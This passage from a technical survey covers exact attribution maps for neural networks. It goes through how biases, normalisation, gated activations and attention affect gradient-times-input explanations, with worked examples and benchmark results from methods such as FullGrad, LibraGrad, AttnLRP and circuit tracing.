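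Since the average depends on where the line crosses boundaries, two inputs in the same region can receive different rankings of their features. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when neither input exceeds 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both do. Integrated Gradients assigns 2.5 to x₁ and 3.5 to x₂ at (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4), although the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at both points. The example shows a weakness of Integrated Gradients, but the impossibility result doesn't apply to this function, because neither formula has an intercept and the gradient alone would be both complete and constant on each region.

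Biases are harder to ignore when the gradient is zero, because they then account for the whole output. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the slope is 0, so the input's contribution is 0. Full-gradients assign 1 to the outer bias and 0 to the inner one, because the ReLU is off. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 assigns 1 to x, because the output rises by 1 between the baseline and x = 2. With a baseline of 1.5 it assigns 0 to x, because the output is constant over that interval.

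Srinivas and Fleuret prefer to credit the biases because that avoids choosing a baseline. This attribution correctly describes the function near x = 2, where the output is constant. But it doesn't show that the output is 1 only because x is large enough, which is probably what a user wants to know.

### How much trained networks rely on biases

Many biases are hidden in normalisation layers. At test time, batch normalisation turns a pre-activation z into γ(z − μ)/s + β, where γ and β are trained and μ and s are a mean and a spread stored during training. It therefore adds a bias of β − γμ/s, even if the layer before it has none. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that such implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. But Böhle and colleagues point out that if a layer computes its mean from the current input, subtracting that mean is a linear operation on the input, so only β adds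 a bias.

Böhle and colleagues measured how much the biases affect decisions. They trained ResNet-20 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with B-cos transforms in place of the linear units and a different type of normalisation in each network. For every test image, they calculated how much of the gap between the two highest logits came from b(x). The biases explained most of the gap with batch normalisation and with instance normalisation, which normalises each channel within one image. They were not decisive with layer normalisation, which normalises all the activations for one image together. With position normalisation, which works across the channels at one location, they tended to narrow the gap. A contribution map can therefore omit most of what separates the top two classes in some networks.

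In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) used a cruder test, setting all biases to zero in more than 20 published ImageNet classifiers. Performance collapsed in the networks with batch normalisation, but five of the six networks without it lost less than a percentage point of accuracy. In these six, removing the biases mostly scaled the logits down by a constant factor, which made the networks less confident but left the ranking of the classes almost intact.

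The collapse occurred because the trained weights had come to depend on the biases, but networks with batch normalisation don't necessarily need biases to do the task. Grabska-Barwińska gradually shrank the biases of a ResNet-50 to zero while retraining its other weights to match the original outputs, and the network recovered more than 99% of its performance.

### Putting the biases on the map

In a convolutional network, each bias acts at every position of a feature map, so its contributions form an image that one can enlarge and lay over the input. Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad method does this for every channel, takes absolute values, rescales each map to between 0 and 1, and adds the results to the input's contribution map. Taking absolute values and rescaling destroy completeness. FullGrad also omits the biases of fully connected layers. Without these changes, the contributions would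 sum to f(x), as Sarpong and Commey note, whereas those of Integrated Gradients sum to the difference between f(x) and a baseline output.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested FullGrad on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, by blacking out the pixels with the lowest scores. The output changed less than with the other methods they tried, including Integrated Gradients, so FullGrad was better at identifying unimportant pixels. They also tested it on turning an 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, which depends on the sign of the evidence. FullGrad did poorly on this task until they dropped the absolute values and the rescaling.

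Grabska-Barwińska doubts that the bias terms explain why FullGrad works. The decomposition can stop at any layer, since that layer's activations times their gradients, plus the bias terms from the layers above, still add up to the output. In VGG-16, the activation maps identified the relevant parts of an image better than the bias maps did at every layer. Averaging activation maps over several layers also beat a version of FullGrad. These results suggest that FullGrad works because it combines information from many layers, and that accounting exactly for the output matters little. In the ResNet-50 retrained without biases, the maps of individual layers became more accurate, but the best explanations, which came from the top layers, did not improve.

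The remainder can also be divided among the input features, so that each feature again has a single number. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats methods that do this as a separate class. One such method, from *Bias Also Matters* (Wang, Zhou and Bilmes, 2019), sends the biases back through the network and divides them among the inputs of each layer.

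The difficulty is choosing a rule for the division. At (2, 1), the inputs to unit A supply 2 and −1 to its pre-activation, and its bias adds 2 to the output. Here are three ways to divide that 2:

| Rule for the bias | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Divide it equally | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| In proportion to the size of each input term | 7.33 | −0.33 | 7 |
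| In proportion to each signed input term | 10 | −3 | 7 |

The last three rows are complete, but the network's computation gives no reason to prefer one over the others. The signed rule also becomes unstable when the input terms nearly cancel, since it divides by their sum.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output score back through the layers, usually assigns part of that score to the biases and doesn't pass that part on to the inputs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that the input tokens' scores therefore add up to the logit only if all biases are set to zero. Programmers can check their code by setting the biases to zero and comparing the sum with the logit.

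### Classifiers without biases

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, remove the biases before training. They were looking for a cheap way to compute Integrated Gradients, which normally takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations per input. Suppose that F(αx) = αᵏF(x) for every positive α, with k at least 1. Then the derivative at αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times the derivative at x, and integrating over α from 0 to 1 gives

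IGᵢ(x) = (1/k) xᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ

for a zero baseline. With k = 1, as in a bias-free ReLU network, this is gradient times input, the contribution map. With k = 2, as for the product x₁x₂, gradient times input is twice as large as Integrated Gradients.

Hesse and colleagues trained three ImageNet classifiers with and without biases. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring classes. The last two columns give the average relative difference between gradient times input and a numerical estimate of Integrated Gradients.

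| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences that remain without biases come from the numerical estimate. For sufficiently smooth models, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves the looser result that any attribution method satisfying completeness and two other common axioms equals gradient times input plus a remainder. Judging by the figures for the ordinary networks, this remainder can be large.

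The time saved matters most when the training objective includes attributions, for example to stop a network from relying on the background. Hesse and colleagues estimate that training a ResNet-50 this way would take about 130 times as long with a sampling method of comparable quality. The bias-free AlexNet also kept its accuracy when they reduced the contrast of the test images, while the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy fell sharply.

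Removing biases can reduce accuracy more than the table suggests. Böhle and colleagues retrained eleven standard ImageNet classifiers without biases in the convolution and normalisation layers, and top-1 accuracy fell by 0.8 to 7.3 percentage points compared with the published versions. VGG-11 went from 70.4% to 69.6%, ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 73.5% and ResNet-101 from 77.4% to 70.1%. Without biases, ResNet-101 was less accurate than the much smaller ResNet-34, so part of the loss probably comes from training difficulties that better settings might fix.

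Removing the biases also fixes the contribution map's baseline at zero. According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), networks with biases often output values close to zero for a zero input, which makes this baseline reasonable, though still arbitrary.

Networks without bias parameters can also learn substitutes for them. Böhle and colleagues found that some of their bias-free classifiers used the image border, which is present in every picture, to add a large positive amount to all the logits. Features of the object then lowered the logits of the wrong classes. The contribution maps showed this correctly, so they highlighted the border instead of the object. Subtracting the average map over all classes removed the effect, as did changing the training targets. A substitute is even easier to learn when the input encodes each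 brightness value s as both s and 1 − s, because the two always add up to 1.

### Denoisers whose rows are filters

Networks that remove noise from images can perform better without biases. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) trained DnCNN, a 20-layer denoiser, on images with random noise. The noise's standard deviation σ ranged up to 30, 55 or 100, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Within the training range, the bias remainder was small and W(x)x accounted for most of the denoising. At higher noise levels, the remainder grew extremely fast and performance dropped sharply.

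Mohan and colleagues then removed every additive constant, including those in batch normalisation. Across four architectures, the bias-free versions performed as well as the originals within the training range of noise levels and kept working outside it, even at more than ten times the training noise. Scaling explains part of this. Dividing an image with noise level σ = 90 by nine gives a dimmer image with σ = 10. A bias-free network's output scales with its input, so the network can handle the first image if it has learned to handle dim images with little noise. Mohan and colleagues say that their observations don't fully explain the generalisation. Removing biases didn't make networks generalise to new levels of blur.

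A denoiser outputs an image, so W(x) has one row per output pixel. Row i contains the weights the network uses to combine noisy pixels into an estimate of pixel i. In the bias-free networks, each row examined summed to one and acted as a local average, with some negative weights. The averages covered similar areas around the pixel without crossing edges, and they widened as the noise increased. The networks learned from data the kind of adaptive filters that image-processing researchers had previously designed by hand.

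Mohan and colleagues also computed the singular values of W(x), which measure how strongly the matrix passes or suppresses different patterns in the image. Most were close to zero. The matrix passed patterns that resembled features of the clean image and suppressed patterns that looked like unstructured noise. On patches of 1,600 pixels, the sum of the squared singular values, a measure of how many patterns pass, fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ, so the network keeps fewer details as the noise level σ increases. The researchers caution that this analysis is very local, because small changes to the image change the matrix.

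Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, applied the same analysis to diffusion models, which generate images by repeatedly removing noise. If the Jacobian is symmetric, a bias-free denoiser computes

f(y) = Σₖ λₖ(y)⟨y, eₖ(y)⟩eₖ(y),

where the eₖ are perpendicular patterns, called eigenvectors, and the λₖ are the factors by which the network shrinks them. Both depend on the noisy image y. In networks trained on photographs, the patterns were waves that followed contours and filled uniform regions.

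These patterns seem to reflect the networks' own tendencies as well as the data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoisers on artificial images for which the best solution keeps only a few known patterns. The denoisers came close to that solution but also kept some of the unnecessary waves. With enough data, the networks learned nearly the same function from different examples. Two denoisers trained on separate sets of about 100,000 faces generated nearly identical new images from the same starting noise, whereas those trained on 100 or fewer reproduced their training images.

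The symmetry assumption holds for an ideal denoiser, but *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) notes that learned Jacobians are not perfectly symmetric. Mohan and colleagues found approximate symmetry, whereas Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, measured an asymmetry ‖J − Jᵀ‖/‖J‖ of 0.93, about 2,400 times the value for a symmetric blur. The rows of such a network's Jacobian are still exact filters, but describing the network as shrinking a single set of patterns is no longer exactly correct. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) avoids the problem by making the denoiser the gradient of a scalar function, which guarantees a symmetric Jacobian.

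Markou's network has 0.82 million parameters and no biases. On Kodak24, a standard set of colour photographs, it scored 32.51 decibels for image quality (higher is better) at noise level σ = 25. DnCNN scored 32.14, and Restormer, which has 26 million parameters, scored 33.04. Training covered noise up to about σ = 64, and quality fell smoothly as noise increased to σ = 200. Markou didn't train a version with biases, so these results don't isolate the effect of removing them. Scaling the input by a power of two scaled the output by exactly the same factor, but with a single layer normalisation the relative error rose to about 0.9.

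The filter interpretation also helps detect memorised training images. *JaRS* (2026) finds that, at intermediate noise levels, diffusion denoisers preserve the average brightness of content they haven't memorised. It uses the Jacobian's row sums to locate memorised regions.

*Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) obtains f(y) = J(y)y by wrapping the network so that scaling the input scales the output, without removing any biases inside it. This works even for SwinIR, a transformer. When SwinIR was trained only at noise level σ = 25 and tested at σ = 5, the original network blurred the image too much, while the wrapped version kept filters that followed the edges and gave a better result.

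A simple wrapper of this kind divides the image by its length ‖y‖, runs the network and multiplies the output by ‖y‖. If the network computes Wy + b on a region, the wrapped version computes Wy + ‖y‖b. The bias term now grows with ‖y‖, so the Jacobian includes it. Pixel j receives b yⱼ²/‖y‖ of this term, which is proportional to the pixel's squared value. The rank-one map from the first section divides an entire output in the same way. The wrapped network's map is complete, but the way it divides the bias term among pixels doesn't depend on what the network detected.

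## Extending the map to transformers: smooth activations, normalisation and attention

A transformer's output doesn't scale in proportion to its input, even when the network has no biases, so multiplying its Jacobian by the input doesn't reproduce the output. An exact matrix still exists, but obtaining it requires choosing which parts of the computation to treat as constants.

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a trained vector, its embedding. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Skip connections add each one's input to its output, and normalisation layers keep the vectors' size steady. The model then multiplies the last token's vector by a matrix to get a logit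 for every possible next token. The weight matrices and skip connections already fit the composition rule, but the activation functions, normalisation and attention need separate treatment.

### Why the ordinary Jacobian fails

Many language models use a smooth activation function such as Swish, which is Swish(z) = zσ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises gradually from 0 to 1. At z = 1 the output is 0.731, but the slope is

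σ(z) + zσ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = 0.928.

The second term appears because the gate σ(z) changes with z, whereas a ReLU's gate is constant on either side of zero. Slope times input therefore overshoots the output by 27%. At z = −2 it even has the wrong sign, +0.182 when the output is −0.238.

Root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation divides a vector by r(x), the square root of the mean of its squared entries. For x = (1, 7), r is 5 and the output is (0.2, 1.4). The Jacobian there has rows (0.196, −0.028) and (−0.028, 0.004), and multiplying it by x gives (0, 0) instead of the output. This happens because scaling x by a positive factor scales r by the same factor and leaves the output unchanged, so a small step along x has no effect. The product is also zero for layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. In practice, software adds a small constant ε to the variance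 to avoid dividing by zero, so the product is the output multiplied by ε/(variance + ε), which is about a millionth when the variance is 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶.

Attention combines both kinds of trouble. For token i, one attention head computes

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ,

where V is a trained matrix and the attention weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The weights come from a softmax over scores, and each score is the dot product of a "query" computed from token i and a "key" computed from token j, divided by a constant. Suppose that two tokens have the one-number embeddings 1 and 2, and that all the trained matrices equal 1. For the second token the scores are 2 and 4, the weights are 0.119 and 0.881, and the output is 1.881. The derivatives with respect to the two embeddings are −0.091 and 1.196, so the Jacobian times the input gives 2.301. The first derivative is negative because a larger first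 embedding would take attention away from the second token, which has the larger value.

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) traces all these failures to multiplication and division. If two functions each satisfy J(x)x = f(x), then J(x)x is twice the output for their product, as it was for x₁x₂ in the first section, and zero for their quotient. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali et al., 2022) had already identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable.

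### Holding the gates fixed

Smooth activations, normalisation and attention each multiply a linear term by a factor that depends on the input. If we hold that factor at its current value, the operation becomes multiplication by a matrix.

| Operation | Factor to hold | Linear term |
|---|---|---|
| Swish, zσ(z) | σ(z) | z |
| GELU, zΦ(z) | Φ(z) | z |
| RMS normalisation, x/r(x) | 1/r(x) | x |
| Layer normalisation, (x − m(x))/s(x) | 1/s(x) | x − m(x) |
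| Attention, Σⱼ aᵢⱼVxⱼ | aᵢⱼ | Vxⱼ |

GELU is another smooth activation, in which Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The mean m(x) can stay in the linear term because averaging is linear.

In the examples above, multiplying the inputs by the held factors reproduces the outputs. The gate 0.731 times 1 is 0.731, the matrix I/5 turns (1, 7) into (0.2, 1.4), and the row (0.119, 0.881) times (1, 2) gives 1.881. For a ReLU, holding the gate fixed does not change the derivative, so the same procedure returns the ordinary Jacobian.

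If we stack the token vectors as the rows of a matrix X, an attention head computes A(X)XVᵀ, where A(X) contains the attention weights. The graph convolutional networks in the second section have the same form, with one matrix to the left of X and another to the right. Their left matrix is fixed in advance by the graph, whereas an attention head computes it from the input. A layer with several heads adds together one such product per head.

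Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a revised and retitled version of the paper mentioned in the first section, applies this to whole language models. Software for automatic differentiation has a "detach" function that leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass and treats it as a constant in the backward pass. Golden detaches every factor of this kind and then asks the software for the Jacobian. The model's output doesn't change. The result, the detached Jacobian J⁺, has one matrix per input token, and

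y = Σᵢ J⁺ᵢ(x)xᵢ,

where y is the final vector from which the model computes its logits. In Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with three billion parameters, each vector has 3,072 entries, so each token's matrix has about 9.4 million. As in a ReLU network, explaining a single logit takes one backward pass, and adding up the contributions of a token's embedding entries gives one number for the token. The equation requires layers without biases, which many open-weight language models have. Otherwise there is a bias remainder, as in ReLU networks.

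A detached Jacobian is exact at its own input, but it predicts the effect of small changes less accurately than the ordinary derivative does. For example, raising z from 1 to 1.1 raises Swish(z) to 0.825. Holding the gate at its value for z = 1 gives an estimate of 0.804, while the ordinary derivative gives 0.824. Golden, Sandler and York (2025), in *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology*, call transformers "point-wise" linear for this reason, and ReLU networks piecewise linear. For their own work on genes, they chose ReLU networks without biases, whose maps hold throughout a region. In simulated data, averaging the Jacobian over the test points accurately recovered the separate effect of each gene variant.

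Golden argues that it matters less in language models whether the map holds for nearby inputs, because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens and never the points in between. This is a fair reply to concerns about tiny changes, but replacing one word with another is a large jump in embedding space that also changes the attention weights and gates, so the detached Jacobian can't predict its effect either.

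### Several exact maps for one gated unit

Llama 3 and many other models use a gated unit called SwiGLU in their MLPs. It computes two linear functions of its input, a and b, and outputs Swish(a)·b. With a = 1 and b = 2, the output is 1.462. Either a or b could serve as the linear term.

| What is constant | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish(a) | 0 | 1.462 | 1.462 |
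| σ(a) and b | 1.462 | 0 | 1.462 |
| Half of each of the above | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.462 |
| Nothing (ordinary Jacobian) | 1.855 | 1.462 | 3.317 |

The first three rows are all exact, but they can give different explanations. If a responds to the word "not" and b to the word "good", the first row attributes the whole output to "good" and the second attributes it to "not". Mehri and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of these two options is also exact if the weights add up to 1. The weights need not be positive, so one could give the second option a weight of 3 and the first a weight of −2, which assigns 4.386 to a and −2.924 to b.

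Golden holds the gating term constant and so gives all the credit to b, while LibraGrad gives half to each factor. The equal split can be justified using Shapley values, which the second section introduced. With a baseline of zero, the product stays at zero until both factors are present, so whichever factor is added second contributes the entire output, and each comes second in half of the orders. This is a reasonable way to divide a joint effect, but it relies on adding and removing factors, which the forward pass never does.

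The choice is narrower for the other operations. If we credit Swish through its gate, holding z constant and differentiating σ(z), we get 0.197 at z = 1, where Swish outputs 0.731. The gate equals 0.5 at z = 0, so no matrix can reproduce it there without an added constant. The same is true of the softmax, which gives equal positive weights when all scores are zero. Mehri and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the gradient between two factors only when each has an exact map of its own, and otherwise sending all of it through the factor that does. Under this rule, attention must send the whole gradient through the values Vxⱼ. This ensures completeness, but it doesn't mean that the attention weights matter less to the prediction than the values do.

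### Golden's measurements on language models

Golden's first version covered open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. The relative error (the length of the error vector divided by that of the output vector) rose from 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic to about 10⁻³ in 16-bit. The revised version focuses on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, up to Qwen 3 14B, and adds demonstrations on DeepSeek R1 (an 8-billion-parameter distilled version), Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2. In 64-bit arithmetic the error was below 10⁻¹³. Since the error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, it must be rounding error.

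These figures confirm that the code detaches the right terms, but the matrices can reproduce the output exactly without explaining it, for the reasons given in the first section. Golden therefore examined the matrices by computing the singular vectors of each one. Each right singular vector is a pattern in the embedding that the matrix responds to, and the matching left singular vector is the pattern it produces in the output.

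The matrices had very low rank. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, and 3,072 for a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix whose singular values are all equal. Over 100 short phrases, the stable rank for the first token averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Within a model, the stable rank of the map from the embeddings to layer k fell steadily as k increased, although the stable rank of individual layers had a peak near the end.

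To interpret the singular vectors, Golden looked up the tokens whose vectors they most resemble. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The left singular vectors decoded to candidates for the next word, including "most" and "first". The right singular vectors decoded to variants of words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to some tokens with no clear connection to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, which predicts "only", the vectors from early layers were unintelligible. From about layer 25 they decoded to words like "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and in the last layers also to "span", "deck" and "coast".

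The less dominant vectors differed between models. For the phrase "The broken", the second left singular vector in Qwen 3 decoded partly to Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window, all things that can break. Golden found non-English tokens in Qwen 3's vectors for 38 of the 100 phrases, and word fragments for 33.

Some of this follows from the equation alone. When one pattern dominates a matrix and that matrix supplies most of the output, its leading left singular vector must point roughly along the output, and so decodes to the predicted word. The same would be true of the rank-one map from the first section, which explains nothing, and its right singular vector would decode to the input token. The leading vectors are therefore weak evidence that the method gives insight into the model. The second and third vectors are more interesting because the rank-one map has no counterpart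 to them, but interpreting them depends on reading lists of words and judging whether they belong together.

Golden also tried the matrices as a way to steer a model. The procedure computes J⁺ at a middle layer L for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applies it to the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixes the result into the ordinary activation:

λf_L(x_new) + (1 − λ)J⁺_L(x_steer)x_new.

Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. Given a sentence about a trip to Arizona, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about hiking the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture real semantic content, and calls the three published examples pilot results. However, a matrix with one dominant pattern turns almost any vector into a multiple of the same output vector, so multiplying by it may just amount to adding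 a fixed vector for "Golden Gate Bridge", which researchers could already do by other means.

The matrices are slow to compute at scale. Computing them for eight tokens took about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B, and every new sequence needs its own computation. An approximate method that never forms the full matrices found the top 16 singular vectors for inputs of up to 100 tokens, and only the top one for inputs of more than 400. Golden acknowledges that the analysis covers a limited range of examples and proposes computing detached Jacobians over whole datasets to look for common patterns.

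### Corrected gradients for vision transformers

LibraGrad makes nearly the same changes to the backward pass as Golden, but uses them to repair existing attribution methods. It holds attention weights, activation gates and normalisation denominators constant, and halves the gradient on each side of a gated unit. It also tracks the biases, as in the full-gradient identity.

Mehri and colleagues tested whether this produces better explanations. They ranked the parts of an image by attribution, covered them in order, starting with the most important, and measured how much the classifier's performance fell. Performance falls faster when the ranking is better. The table gives average scores for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, over four image collections. Higher is better, and a random ranking scores 26.9.

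| Attribution method | Ordinary gradient | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 37.0 | 38.1 |
| GradCAM+ | 44.5 | 56.8 |
| AttCAT | 49.4 | 61.8 |
| FullGrad+ | 48.1 | 62.8 |

The first row is the contribution map. Making it exact raised its score by only 1.1 points, and on a set of X-ray images the score fell from 25.5 to 21.6. FullGrad+, which adds up contribution maps for every layer's activations and for the biases, gained 14.7 points. Correct gradients evidently help, but mainly when a method applies them to the network's intermediate activations, which fits Grabska-Barwińska's results on convolutional networks.

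### Propagation rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces similar maps without starting from gradients. It passes the output score, called "relevance", back through the network, using a separate rule for each kind of layer. The rule for an activation function passes the unit's relevance to its input unchanged. The relevance of each number can be written as its value times a coefficient. If a Swish unit has output zσ(z) and coefficient g, its relevance is gzσ(z). Passing this unchanged to the input z gives z the coefficient gσ(z), which is what backpropagation gives with the gate σ(z) held constant. By the same argument, passing relevance unchanged through a normalisation layer is equivalent to holding its denominator constant.

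Ali and colleagues used this treatment of normalisation in 2022 and also stopped relevance from flowing through the softmax, in effect freezing attention. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early implementations applied the rules only in the attention blocks, not in the MLPs. Scores from those implementations therefore don't come from an exact map of the whole model.

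Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, let part of the relevance through the softmax. They divide the relevance of each product aᵢⱼVxⱼ equally between the attention weight and the value. The weights' share then goes back to the scores by way of the softmax's own derivative. If score i has the value zᵢ, attention weight sᵢ and incoming relevance Rᵢ, it receives

zᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ).

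These amounts usually don't add up to the incoming relevance. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a hidden bias term, because the softmax isn't zero when its inputs are. In the two-token example, the attention weights receive 0.940, half of the output of 1.881. The two scores receive −0.105 and 0.210 of this, so the hidden bias absorbs 0.835, or 44% of the whole output. However, the negative value reflects the first token's competition for attention, which the map with frozen attention leaves out.

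The benchmark results support this trade for language models. In one test, Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and used the area between the two curves as the score. In the other, models answered questions about a text, and the score was how often the most relevant token was in the correct answer.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, next word | Mixtral 8x7B, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
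|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Rules of Ali and colleagues | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The gap is widest for Mixtral, which adds gated units and a softmax that routes each token to different subnetworks. The two sets of rules perform almost equally on Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention layers. The choice of what to hold constant therefore matters in practice, and it matters more in models with more multiplications. One weakness of the question-answering test, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge, is that it assumes the model relies only on the words of the answer.

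How a method handled attention hardly mattered for vision transformers. Giving extra weight to positive terms in the linear layers raised the score of Ali and colleagues' rules on ViT-B from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP with the same change scored 6.19. The better explanation here came from a less exact map, because the change deliberately departs from the network's own weights to reduce noise.

Later work has made these rules easier to apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches them to the individual operations that automatic differentiation software records, so nobody has to rewrite them for each architecture. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes AttnLRP as the input times a modified gradient, computes it for transformers that forecast time series, and averages the absolute values to rank the input variables. It uses this average as a substitute for the output's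 mean squared sensitivity to each variable. Contribution and sensitivity can differ even in sign, as they did for the first token in the attention example, so this substitution needs some care.

### Frozen attention in circuit tracing

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) also freezes attention and normalisation, but to follow the intermediate steps of a language model's computation, such as recognising that a prompt calls for an acronym. A map from the input tokens straight to the output would merge all these steps into one matrix.

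They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs, rather than holding the MLPs' gates fixed. The transcoder builds these outputs from a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts. When the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model replaced the MLPs, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

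For each prompt they then build a local replacement model. It takes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the original model's run and adds whatever error the transcoder made at each position. Its activations and logits now match the original's exactly. Between one feature and the next, everything is linear, so the influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A = aₛwₛₜ,

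where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is a derivative that they compute with all the nonlinear parts detached. This is an entry of a contribution map, with features in place of pixels or tokens. The entries for t add up to its pre-activation. Whether t then becomes active depends on its threshold, so the model as a whole isn't reduced to one matrix.

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to the output. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly by changing where the model attends, an effect the graph omits because the method freezes attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method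 to explain the attention scores.

Ameisen and colleagues say that an exact match doesn't guarantee that the replacement uses the same mechanisms as the original. The error terms would produce a match however badly the transcoder performed. To test the mechanisms, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph implies. The responses were generally in the expected direction, with some deviations. The reconstruction error can't replace this kind of test, though Golden's steering examples are a loose version of it.

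### Positions as part of the input

Attention on its own takes no account of word order, so transformers need another source of information about position. Older designs add a vector Pᵢ for the position to the token's embedding Eᵢ. The first block then receives Eᵢ + Pᵢ, and the exact map splits into two parts:

J⁺ᵢ(Eᵢ + Pᵢ) = J⁺ᵢEᵢ + J⁺ᵢPᵢ.

An explanation that lists only the words' contributions leaves out the second part. Like the bias remainder, this part comes from trained or fixed constants, but its size depends on the input through J⁺. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) prove that ignoring it breaks completeness, and they observe that all existing propagation methods for transformers ignored it. For this design, they treat each position as a second input and report its contribution separately.

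Llama, Qwen and Gemma instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Position then affects the output only through the attention scores. When we freeze these scores, the contributions of the words add up to the output without any positional term, but the effect of word order is contained in the frozen scores and isn't shown separately. The map for "dog bites man" may therefore assign suitable numbers to all three words without showing that their order mattered.

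Bakish and colleagues recover a positional contribution by building on AttnLRP, which sends relevance back to the queries and keys. They pass this relevance on to the rotation matrices and add it up over all layers. The maps outperformed AttnLRP on image and language tasks, and in some cases the positional part alone did better than standard methods. In images, the positional part was less fragmented and covered more of the object. The final scores keep only positive contributions, so they no longer add up to the output, even though the original objection to the older methods was that they left out the positional share.

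## Why the exact map of an ordinary network is hard to read

A row of an ordinary classifier's exact matrix usually looks like noise when displayed as an image. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, describe such rows as very unstructured and barely related to the input image. Böhle and colleagues add that these rows tend to do poorly in quantitative tests of explanations. The contributions still add up to the logit, apart from any bias remainder, but the rows are hard to read because ordinary training doesn't require their directions to resemble what the network detects.

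### Alignment for a whole network

Let w(x) be one row of W(x). The output it produces is

f(x) = w(x)·x = ‖w(x)‖ ‖x‖ cos(w(x), x).

The cosine is the row's weight-input alignment. It has the same form as for a single unit, except that w(x) now changes with the input. For the three-unit network from the second section, it takes these values:

| Input | Row | Output | Length of row | Length of input | Alignment |
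|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (3, −1) | 5 | 3.16 | 2.24 | 0.707 |
| (1, 2) | (−2, 4) | 6 | 4.47 | 2.24 | 0.600 |

The second input has the higher output but the lower alignment, because its row is longer.

To see what the cosine measures, split the row at (2, 1) into a part along the input and a part at right angles to it:

(3, −1) = (2, 1) + (1, −2).

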